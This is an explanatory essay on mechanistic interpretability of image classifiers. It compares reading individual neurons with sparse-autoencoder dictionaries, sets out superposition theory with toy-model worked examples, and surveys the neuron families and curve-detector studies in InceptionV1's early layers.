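# Interpreting vision models layer by layer: individual neurons, sparse autoencoders, and the depth at which one gives way to the other

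## What is being compared: neurons, learned dictionaries and the meaning of "early"

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each category on a fixed list ("tabby cat", "fire engine"). It does this through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a large array of numbers whose meaning nobody chose. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what those numbers stand for and how the network computes each layer's numbers from the previous layer's.

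The easiest unit of analysis is the neuron, because a network already comes divided into neurons and each can be described by what it responds to. The alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that re-expresses a layer's activity in a larger set of units, with only a few active at once. A common view is that neurons are good enough in the early layers, near the pixels, and that SAEs become necessary deeper in. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), for instance, uses the early layers of one image classifier as an example of where many neurons "clearly correspond to features".

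### Neurons in a convolutional network

That classifier is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced it, and its neurons are the most closely studied of any vision model. It is a convolutional network, meaning each layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image.

The first layer has 64 such sets, or filters. Each is a block of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The filter moves across a 224-by-224 image in steps of two pixels. At each stop it multiplies its weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products and a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces any negative total with zero. Each filter produces a 112-by-112 map of responses, so the layer produces 64 maps. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's maps as input.

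*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, meaning which filter is responding. Here, a neuron is one channel, a single detector applied at every position in the image. (*Building Blocks* uses "neuron" for one cell of the cube, which would give the first layer about 800,000 neurons instead of 64.) The values of all the channels at one position form the activation vector at that position, which in the first layer is a list of 64 numbers. Activation space is the space of these vectors, with one axis per neuron, and describing a layer in the neuron basis means describing it axis by axis.

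After three ordinary convolutions, InceptionV1 switches to Inception modules. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel with a pooling path that takes local maxima, then joins the resulting channels into one longer vector. The first module's 256 channels break down as 64 + 128 + 32 + 32, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

### Neurons in a vision transformer

Most newer vision models use a different design. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from language models with as few changes as possible. The model cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224 image yields 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also has one extra vector that belongs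 to no patch, and it predicts the image's category from that vector's final value.

Twelve blocks then update these vectors. If *r* is the collection of vectors going into a block, the block computes

$$r' = r + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(r)), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(r'))$$

LN is a rescaling step. MSA is self-attention, which moves information between patches at any distance. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a two-layer network that works on each patch separately. It expands the patch's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applies a smooth function similar to the ReLU to each unit, and reduces the result back to 768 numbers.

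Both halves of the block *add* their output to a running vector at each patch, called the residual stream. Some papers treat its 768 coordinates as neurons, but there is a good reason not to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every component reads from the stream and writes to it through an arbitrary linear map. One could therefore rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, which would change the coordinates but leave the model's function the same. In theory, then, a coordinate is no more likely to be meaningful than a random direction. This is not quite true in practice. In the language models they examined, some coordinates take on extreme values, which they tentatively attribute to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training.

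The axes are special in the MLP's hidden layer because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so a rotation would change what the model computes. These hidden units are the transformer's neurons, and the Base model has 36,864 of them (12 layers × 3,072 units). Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress that special axes make features more likely to line up with neurons but don't guarantee it.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

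A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, whether by one neuron or by several together. A more precise definition is hard to give. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would admit mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property people can understand, is too narrow because a network may detect something for which people have no concept. The third, which they use, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward for comparing neurons with something else, because it defines features in terms of neurons.

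Most of the field assumes that features are directions in activation space. If a layer represents a curve at strength *a*₁ and a patch of fur at strength *a*₂, its activation vector is *a*₁ times the curve direction plus *a*₂ times the fur direction. A feature that one neuron carries alone points along that neuron's axis, and a feature that several neurons share points between their axes. The interpretability company Goodfire disputes this assumption, arguing that networks often represent concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes, which methods based on straight lines will only approximate.

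Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out the programme of studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Unit 55 of mixed4e, a layer fairly deep in the network, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Feature visualisation, which synthesises an image to activate a chosen neuron strongly, suggests that the unit is not detecting a subtle visual resemblance between them. The images contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. Neurons that respond to several unrelated patterns are called polysemantic, and those that respond to only one are called monosemantic.

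A neuron can respond to very different images and still have one meaning, so variety alone does not make it polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads that fires whether the dog faces left or right. The network builds it by detecting the two cases separately and then merging them. Deciding whether a neuron has one meaning or several is a judgement call, and it gets harder when the neuron's subject has no everyday name.

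Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features. Nobody can tell from that weight which of these relations the network relies on.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works when the features rarely occur together. *Zoom In* gives an example. The layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than giving it a neuron of its own.

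Polysemanticity can be observed in a neuron, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained language models under constraints that ruled out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. So a polysemantic neuron in an early layer would not by itself show that the layer has more features than neurons.

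### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and only a few are present at any one place in an image, then it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activation vectors. That is dictionary learning, a problem older than its use on neural networks, and an SAE is a cheap way of solving it approximately. Let *x* be one activation vector of length *d*. The SAE encodes it as a list *z* of *n* numbers and decodes that list into x̂, an approximation of *x*:

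$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The function σ is usually a ReLU. Each entry of *z* is a latent. The column of *W*_dec that belongs to a latent is its dictionary element, the direction in activation space which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it switches on. The vector *b* is a fixed offset, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back, and *b*_enc sets a threshold for every latent. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

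$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with at least as many latents as the layer has neurons could simply copy its input, and we would learn nothing from it. Training could still make the penalty negligible by shrinking the latents and lengthening the dictionary elements to compensate. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing every element's length at one.

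This loss does not measure whether the latents are interpretable or how the rest of the network uses *x*. If the latents are interpretable, that is a by-product of sparsity, and researchers have to check it separately.

A layer with two neurons is enough to see the machinery work. Suppose it represents three features, along three directions of length one: cat faces along (1, 0), dog snouts along (0, 1), and car fronts along (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic, since a car front activates both. A car front at strength 5 gives *x* = (3, 4). Now take an SAE whose three dictionary elements are exactly those directions, with no biases and λ = 0.1. Two obvious codes rebuild *x* perfectly:

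- *z* = (3, 4, 0), a cat face and a dog snout, at a cost of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7
- *z* = (0, 0, 5), one car front, at a cost of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

Training favours the option with the lower loss, which is the car front. The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate its features. Lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.005 off the sparsity penalty, so the loss falls to 0.4975.

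Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage with a variant called TopK. It computes all the latents, keeps the *k* largest, and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK needs no sparsity term, because *k* fixes the number of active latents directly. In the two-neuron layer, if the encoder weights equal the dictionary elements and *k* = 1, the raw values of the latents are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the exact input. A plain ReLU with the same weights would leave all three latents active and reconstruct the vector as (6, 8), twice the correct length, so a ReLU encoder has to learn thresholds or negative weights that silence the first two.

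An SAE is trained to explain each input with few active elements, and the sparse explanation can be wrong. In this example, a patch that really contained a cat face at strength 3 and a dog snout at strength 4 would give the same vector (3, 4) and get the same code, one car front. Dictionary elements can also coincide with neurons, as the first two do here, while the third has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the nearer neuron. An element close to a single neuron is called axis-aligned. If the neurons in a layer really were the features, a well-trained SAE should return mostly axis-aligned elements, so an SAE can be used to test whether the neurons are the features.

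The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of the vector, *n*/*d*, and it varies widely. Bricken and colleagues used factors from 1 to 256 on a small language model. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used 24,576 latents on the 768-number residual stream of a vision transformer, a factor of 32. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a factor of 2 in that network's first layer and 8 in its fourth and fifth. The experimenter chooses the factor, so an SAE with eight times as many latents as neurons is not evidence that the layer has eight times as many features.

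Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older form of dictionary learning, stacks many activation vectors into a matrix and approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers. Each vector is therefore approximated by adding a few shared directions, without subtracting any. This suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are also never negative.

The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Papers on SAEs commonly call the latents "features", which assumes that the method has worked. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) even calls them "neurons".

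### Which layers are early

In InceptionV1, "early" means the first five layers, a settled but somewhat arbitrary cutoff. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorted the neurons in these layers into families, and later work has kept to the same five layers.

| Layer | Operation | Positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
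| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56 × 56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | Inception module | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| Total | | | 1,056 |

Seven more modules follow the five early layers, which hold about 18 per cent of the channels if one counts the output of every layer. The early total leaves out 272 channels inside the two early Inception modules, where 1×1 convolutions reduce the number of channels before the larger filters. *An Overview of Early Vision* treats these 272 channels as part of the weights, not as neurons, even though a ReLU follows them.

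"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" covers the layers up to mixed3b because they are easy to study, being close to the input, with few neurons and short chains of computation. That is little evidence about whether anything changes after mixed3b. The paper describes mixed3b as straddling two levels of abstraction, with simple colour detectors next to crude detectors for heads. This layer also contains 45 per cent of the early neurons, so any statistic about "early neurons" in InceptionV1 is weighted heavily towards the deepest of the early layers.

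Vision transformers have no such list. The natural counterpart is the first few blocks out of twelve, but there "early" no longer implies that a neuron depends on only a small part of the image. A neuron in conv2d0 depends on a square 7 pixels wide, and judging by the filter sizes and strides, even a neuron in mixed3b depends on a square at most 91 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. In a transformer, attention spans the whole image from the first block on, so an early neuron can depend on every patch even though little computation comes before it.

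### Three meanings of "neurons suffice"

The claim that neurons suffice in early layers can mean that most neurons there have a clear meaning (clarity), that the neurons together cover all the features the layer represents (coverage), or that explanations in terms of neurons account for what the network computes (function). People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false.

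Each neuron in a layer can be clear without the neurons together covering everything the layer represents. Suppose each curve detector in a layer responds cleanly to curves in one orientation, but some orientations in between have no detector. Studying the neurons one by one would turn up nothing wrong. If the layer represents the missing orientations across neurons that also respond to other things, only a method that examines combinations of neurons will find them. Gorton reports this pattern in mixed3b, along with other "missing features" that no single neuron reveals.

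Coverage is also the hardest of the three to establish. One missing feature refutes it, but confirming it would require checking the neurons against a complete list of the layer's features, which nobody has. This may be why the criteria Bricken and colleagues set for a good decomposition leave it out. They want to be able to interpret when each element is active, to find downstream effects that fit the interpretation, and to have the elements together explain a significant portion of what the layer does. The first criterion is clarity, and the other two concern function.

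Neurons have a built-in advantage over SAEs in preserving a layer's function, because they are the layer's output. A description in the neuron basis therefore loses nothing, whereas an SAE always leaves some error. When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activity in the language model GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. But reproducing a layer's activity exactly doesn't explain it, so we need to compare the verbal descriptions of neurons and SAE latents. The description "this neuron detects left-bending curves" leaves out the neuron's weaker and odder responses, and those omissions ought to count against neurons just as reconstruction error counts against SAEs.

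Clarity, coverage and function can each be judged in absolute terms or by comparison. Neurons may be clear enough in a layer where dictionary elements are clearer still. The changeover depth is comparative. It is the layer beyond which dictionary elements explain the model clearly better than neurons do. It need not be the same for clarity, coverage and function, and it need not exist at all. Even for one of the three, it may depend on the measure used. Chiaburu and colleagues scored vision SAEs on several established measures of interpretability and found that the measures did not correlate with one another or with an automated score that the team had checked against human judgement.

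## What theory predicts about depth

According to Elhage and colleagues, two opposing pressures determine whether a layer's features align with its neurons. The ReLU after the layer favours alignment, while having more features than neurons works against it. InceptionV1 applies the same ReLU at every depth, so if its neurons are harder to interpret in deeper layers, the features must explain why.

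### Why a feature would line up with a neuron

A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from any other set of axes. If a layer has two neurons whose values before the ReLU are (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same starting vector is (1.41, 0). A ReLU applied there changes nothing, so turning the axes back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, one cannot rotate such a layer and cancel the rotation in the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged and regard this as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

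Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, try to get from there to an argument that single neurons should be meaningful. They divide the space of a layer's totals into regions, or quadrants, according to which totals are positive. With *K* neurons there are 2^*K* quadrants. The ReLU leaves the all-positive quadrant alone and sends the all-negative one to zero. In *K* quadrants only one neuron stays active, and the ReLU flattens everything there onto that neuron's axis. In *K*(*K* − 1)/2 quadrants two neurons stay active, and so on up. (The appendix gives *K* − 1 for this number, although its own drawing for three neurons shows three such quadrants. It also puts each neuron's share of the quadrants at *K*!, when a neuron is active in half of them, 2^(*K*−1).)

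Data fall unevenly across the quadrants. A neuron that is often active alone must represent everything in its quadrant by itself, and Klindt and colleagues conjecture that these are the interpretable neurons. Their only evidence is a correlation, in which neurons whose activity tracks the layer's average activity tend to score lower on their automated index of interpretability.

This heuristic argument explains why a single neuron might represent an input, but not why that neuron would respond to only one kind of thing. If cats and cars both land in the quadrant where only neuron 1 is active, the ReLU reduces both to a single number on the same axis, which is likely to make the neuron polysemantic. The argument also requires most neurons to be inactive most of the time. In a layer of 64 neurons, only 64 of the 2^64 quadrants leave exactly one neuron active, so data spread evenly across the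 quadrants would almost never land in one of those 64.

A simpler reason for features to align with neurons is that the network computes nonlinear functions in its neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute value of each input feature, which takes two ReLU neurons per feature because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). When the features appeared often in the inputs, each neuron learned to respond to a single feature.

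None of this carries over directly to a transformer's residual stream, because no pointwise nonlinearity such as a ReLU acts on it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, points out that if the model normalises the stream only by its overall size, the stream can be rotated, and the weights adjusted to match, without changing what the model computes. Vision transformers commonly use a normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but it gives no reason to read the coordinates one by one. Nor does the fact that some coordinates stand out in practice. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats the usual explanation, that they are a side effect of the optimiser Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

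The quadrant argument does apply approximately to the hidden units of the transformer's MLPs, and there is some evidence from language models that these units form a privileged basis. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the 50 best units in each of four early layers detected particular compound words better than 50 directions from a randomly mixed version of the same activations. The paper also presents compound words as a case of superposition, so features can be spread over many neurons even when the basis is privileged.

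### When sharing neurons pays

Elhage and colleagues studied the opposing pressure in toy models, where they could decide in advance what the features were. Each input is a list of *n* feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions *m* and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

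Column *i* of *W* is feature *i*'s direction in the small space. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model keeps depends on how often they occur. When all five are always present, the model gives the two most important ones an axis each and drops the rest. At *S* = 0.8 it keeps four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At *S* = 0.9 it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

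The pentagon is small enough to work by hand. Take five directions of length one, each 72 degrees from the next, with no bias. If one feature is present at strength 1, the model reads each feature by projecting *h* onto that feature's direction:

- the true feature reads 1
- its two neighbours read cos 72° ≈ 0.31, though they are absent
- the two far features read cos 144° ≈ −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero

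Two false readings of 0.31 remain, for a total squared error of about 0.19. The model makes this error whenever one feature occurs alone. Dropping a feature gives a squared error of 1 each time that feature occurs. Interference is worse when features occur together. If all five are present at once, their directions cancel and *h* is zero, so the model gives the same output as it does when no features are present.

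How often features occur together therefore determines which arrangement is best. The table gives the expected total error for five equally important features that occur independently and have strength 1 when present. The model outputs the average value of each feature it does not store.

| Chance that a feature is present | Two features, one per axis | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
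|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.0297 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

At 0.5, one feature per axis has by far the lowest error. At 0.01, its error is nearly three times that of either form of sharing. The trained models switch to the pentagon earlier than you would expect from this table, because they also learn a negative bias that cancels the false readings, and longer directions that make up for what the bias subtracts from the true ones. These adjustments reduce the pentagon's error at 0.1 to about 0.11, below that of the pairs.

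Without the ReLU, the readings of −0.81 would also count as errors. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

This model has no true neurons, since one could rotate *h* freely. The absolute-value networks do, and the same thing happens in them. With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when features were present at least 30 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 per cent all of them were highly polysemantic. The numbers of features and neurons never changed, so a shortage of neurons is not enough to cause polysemanticity. When features are common, training leaves the surplus ones out, and the neurons stay monosemantic.

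In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would show the main feature, and the others would appear only among weaker activations. Anyone who judges the neuron by its maximally activating images will therefore mistake it for monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in real language models look similar.

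### From rarity to depth

The first layer of InceptionV1 looks easy to interpret. The 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights of a conv2d0 neuron have the same shape as a small colour image, so one can display them and see what kind of patch the neuron responds to, without a dataset or optimisation. The edges and colours this layer detects are also common in photographs. Deeper layers detect rarer things, such as dog snouts and car wheels, and the argument predicts that rarer features are more likely to share neurons.

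Elhage and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. They say that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and suggest that a natural explanation is that floppy ears are less common than edges. This supports the theory only modestly, because the observation was already familiar when they built the theory, they give no figures for it, and nobody had measured how rare the features in each layer were.

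The early layers also pose a difficulty. First-layer weights are easy to display because they apply directly to pixels, which has nothing to do with superposition. A filter that mixed an edge with an unrelated patch of colour would be just as easy to display. Most positions in an image also contain no horizontal edge, which Elhage and colleagues cite to justify their assumption that features are sparse. An early feature present at one position in ten would already be sparse enough for the pentagon to be the better arrangement.

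Language models show that depth is only a stand-in for how rare features are. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in the *first* MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. They suggest this may be because the layer has to tell apart very rare uses of the same string, such as "die" in English, German and Dutch. If so, early neurons in vision models are clean because of the nature of images rather than because they are early.

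Later layers also have more neurons. InceptionV1's first layer has 64, while the seven modules after mixed3b average nearly 700 each. If the first layer had 60 useful features and a late one had 600, both could give every feature its own neuron, however rare the late features were. This kind of changeover therefore requires useful features to increase faster than neurons, which means more than tenfold between the first layer and the late ones. That is plausible for a network that has to separate 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, but it is a guess, because nobody has counted the features.

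Useful features may also far outnumber neurons at every depth. Elhage and colleagues examined that case with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features that the model learned, and the number per dimension depended only on how rare the features were. Extra width would then not reduce superposition in the deeper layers. But the first layer would also have superposition once its features were rare enough, and superposition would increase with depth.

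So the theory is consistent with either a switch from no superposition to some, or a gradual change with superposition at every depth. The gradual change seems more likely. In the toy models a single feature can jump sharply from having its own dimension to sharing one, but the features in a real layer differ widely in rarity and importance, so they would make that jump at different depths. Another effect works against an increase in superposition with depth, which would make the change even less distinct. A position in a deeper layer depends on a larger patch of the image, so more features can be present there at once, and features that share dimensions interfere when they are present together. Elhage and colleagues list the rarity and importance of features in real models among their open questions, and without those numbers the theory can't predict at which layer the change would happen.

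### A sparse dictionary at the first stage of vision

Dictionary learning was applied to raw images before it was applied to deep layers. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it on image patches in 1996, in a paper on how the visual cortex might represent natural scenes. They looked for a set of elements that could rebuild each patch using only a few at a time, so their objective combined reconstruction and sparsity, as an SAE's does. The learned elements were small, localised, oriented stripes, much like the patterns that excite edge-detecting cells in the first cortical stage of vision. *Sparse Coding with an Overcomplete Basis Set* (1997) extended their method to dictionaries with more elements than the patches had pixels. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of sparse coding as the general way to recover features from superposition.

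The result supports two opposing predictions about the first layer of a convolutional network. The dictionary elements look like that layer's filters, so the filters may already be the natural dictionary, and an SAE trained on their activations would return the neurons. But elements in an overcomplete dictionary compete. An edge at 10 degrees activates the element that fits it best, which suppresses overlapping elements. Ordinary filters within a layer do not compete this way, so the same edge excites every filter tuned to a nearby angle. The sparser description may therefore lie in combinations of filters, even where each filter is a good edge detector.

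The numbers support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they first appear to. An overcomplete dictionary for conv2d0's patches would have more than 147 elements, and the layer has only 64 neurons. However, a patch dictionary needs separate elements for the same edge in different positions, while a convolutional layer covers those positions by moving one filter across the image. Over the whole image, conv2d0 produces 802,816 output values from 150,528 input values, so it has plenty of dimensions for representing the image. Also, an image dictionary describes the structure of images in general, while the network may represent only the part that helps with classification. Olshausen and Field still rule out the idea that a sparse dictionary is natural only once the features have become abstract.

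### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without an excess of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a simple example. If two features are each aligned with one of two neurons, and the pair of features is then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. This happens even though the features remain orthogonal and there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

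A more developed rival explanation is that training produces polysemantic neurons by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) attributes this to several causes, including regularisation and noise. An earlier research report on the same idea, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses a toy model with *n* features and at least as many neurons, *m*. The weights start out random, so each feature begins slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the rest. A penalty on activity shrinks all of a feature's weights equally, while the pressure to represent the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size. The neuron with the largest weight therefore ends up representing the feature.

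Two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting out with the same favourite neuron. In half of those collisions the two weights have opposite signs. One feature then makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, the output ReLU tells them apart, and nothing in training separates them. With *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

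For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64, a quarter of the layer. With 4,096 neurons, it still gives 4. Experiments across this range of widths matched the formula fairly well.

The model is quite artificial. No two features ever occur together in its training data, so sharing a neuron does no harm, and features that did occur together might well push each other onto separate neurons. The mechanism also uses negative activations, which a layer ending in a ReLU doesn't have. The report suggests that context could serve the same purpose if two features never appear in the same kind of image. Other evidence supports the idea that the course of training matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found networks that reached the same loss with different degrees of monosemanticity, and the highest learning rates produced the most monosemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues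 also trained language models whose neurons were polysemantic even though superposition was impossible.

Dividing the formula by *m* gives the polysemantic share of a layer, (*n*/*m*)²/4, which does not depend on how rare the features are. This account therefore predicts that if the ratio of features to neurons is the same in every layer, the share of polysemantic neurons should be too, including in conv2d0. Widening a layer would help only slowly. Superposition is unnecessary once there are as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing persists until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, or 4,096 neurons for 64 features.

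When two features share a neuron by accident, as in the toy model, they lie in opposite directions along one axis. An SAE would then return two perfectly axis-aligned elements for a neuron that has two meanings. The high axis alignment that researchers have measured in real layers is therefore weaker evidence for readable neurons than it seems.

Retraining the same network from different random weights would help distinguish the accounts. Accidental pairings of features should change from run to run, whereas pairings caused by superposition should partly recur because they depend partly on the data. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that shared a dimension tended to be ones that rarely occurred together. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained network.

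## Reading early convolutional neurons one at a time

The best evidence that early neurons are readable comes from Circuits, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. In it, a team led from OpenAI tried to read every neuron in the first layers of InceptionV1. Distill labelled the series early-stage exploratory research. The label is fair for the project as a whole, but the evidence for a few neurons is much stronger than it implies.

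### The working method

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares a neural network to a program whose variables have lost their names. The weights are the code, which nobody can follow without knowing what the variables stand for. So he proposes first working out what the neurons respond to, then reading the weights between them.

The team combined four kinds of evidence about a neuron. One was feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly to increase it. Repeating this many times turns the noise into a pattern. One variant produces several images at once and rewards differences between them, so if a neuron had two unrelated triggers of similar strength, both should appear.

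The second kind of evidence is the photographs that activate the neuron most, which show whether the synthetic pattern resembles anything in real images.

The other two come from the weights. The weights connecting a neuron to one in the previous layer form a small grid, with one number for each relative position. If the earlier neuron responds to vertical lines, the grid shows where a vertical line raises or lowers the later neuron's activation. Outgoing weights show which neurons in the next layer use the result. If a neuron detects curves, we would expect it to feed into detectors for circles and spirals.

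To read weights this way in the Inception modules, the team had to ignore the ReLU between each channel-reducing 1×1 convolution and the larger filter after it, and multiply their weights together. Labels in one layer also rely on labels in the layer before, so a wrong label can spoil later ones. This is less likely in the first five layers because the chains are short.

The team wrote whole articles about some neurons and looked at many others for only a few minutes.

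### The families in each layer

Most of the 64 neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out at its borders, and it responds to edges at the same angle as its stripes. A colour-contrast detector responds to a change between nearly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow.

The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and the next layer shows why this is useful. Let *g* be one filter's weights and *p* a patch of the image. Suppose a vertical edge with its bright side on the left gives the total *g*·*p* = 3. Swapping the bright and dark sides gives −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. The opposite filter gives 0 for the first edge and 3 for the second. A conv2d1 neuron that adds the two responses therefore outputs 3 in both cases:

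$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g\cdot p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-g\cdot p) = |g\cdot p|$$

A complex Gabor neuron, named after the "complex cells" of the visual cortex, responds to an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is darker, and it tolerates small shifts in position. It does this by combining striped filters with their opposites. As an edge moves across a striped filter, the total alternates between positive and negative. The filter gives zero when the total is negative, and the opposite filter responds at many of those positions. Because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, each connection is a single number, which makes this circuit easy to read. The absolute-value toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned the same construction.

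About 25 per cent of the neurons in conv2d2 are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a patch of stripes. Others respond to tiny curves, corners or diverging lines, and one responds to a very small circle. All of these also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. The layer also contains many texture and colour detectors, including some that respond more strongly to one colour in the centre and another around it.

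The next layer, mixed3a, has black-and-white detectors. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and connect them to colour-sensitive neurons in the previous layer, so the detectors respond where those colours are absent. Other neurons in mixed3a detect small circles, and some of these respond to eyes. The layer also has triangle detectors, but the next layer often uses them only to detect several edges at once. "Triangle" therefore describes what excites these neurons, but may be a poor description of what they do for the network.

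Object-boundary detectors appear in mixed3b and combine edges with other signs that one object has ended and another begun, such as a change in colour or texture. The layer also builds spiral, S-shape and full curve detectors out of simpler curves. To respond to hair that parts in a particular direction, its fur detectors combine simpler fur neurons at positions where the hair would converge. A few neurons respond to very small heads.

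Many of these families contain the same pattern in a dozen orientations or colours, which makes a layer much easier to describe. The team suspects that some families are real groupings in the network, but it sees many others as merely convenient categories or has little confidence in them.

### Testing the curve detectors

The team studied ten neurons in mixed3b far more closely than the rest. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. The team expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They chose curves as an intermediate case. Nearly everyone agrees that networks detect edges, but many researchers were sceptical that they detect things like ears and faces.

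The team divided "this neuron detects curves" into several claims. Curves must cause the response, rather than accompany its cause. The neuron must respond to many kinds of curves and have no meaningful second function. The ten neurons together should cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the team optimised the images to differ from one another, so a second trigger of similar strength is unlikely. The method could still miss weaker triggers like those in the toy networks, and maximally activating images would miss them too.

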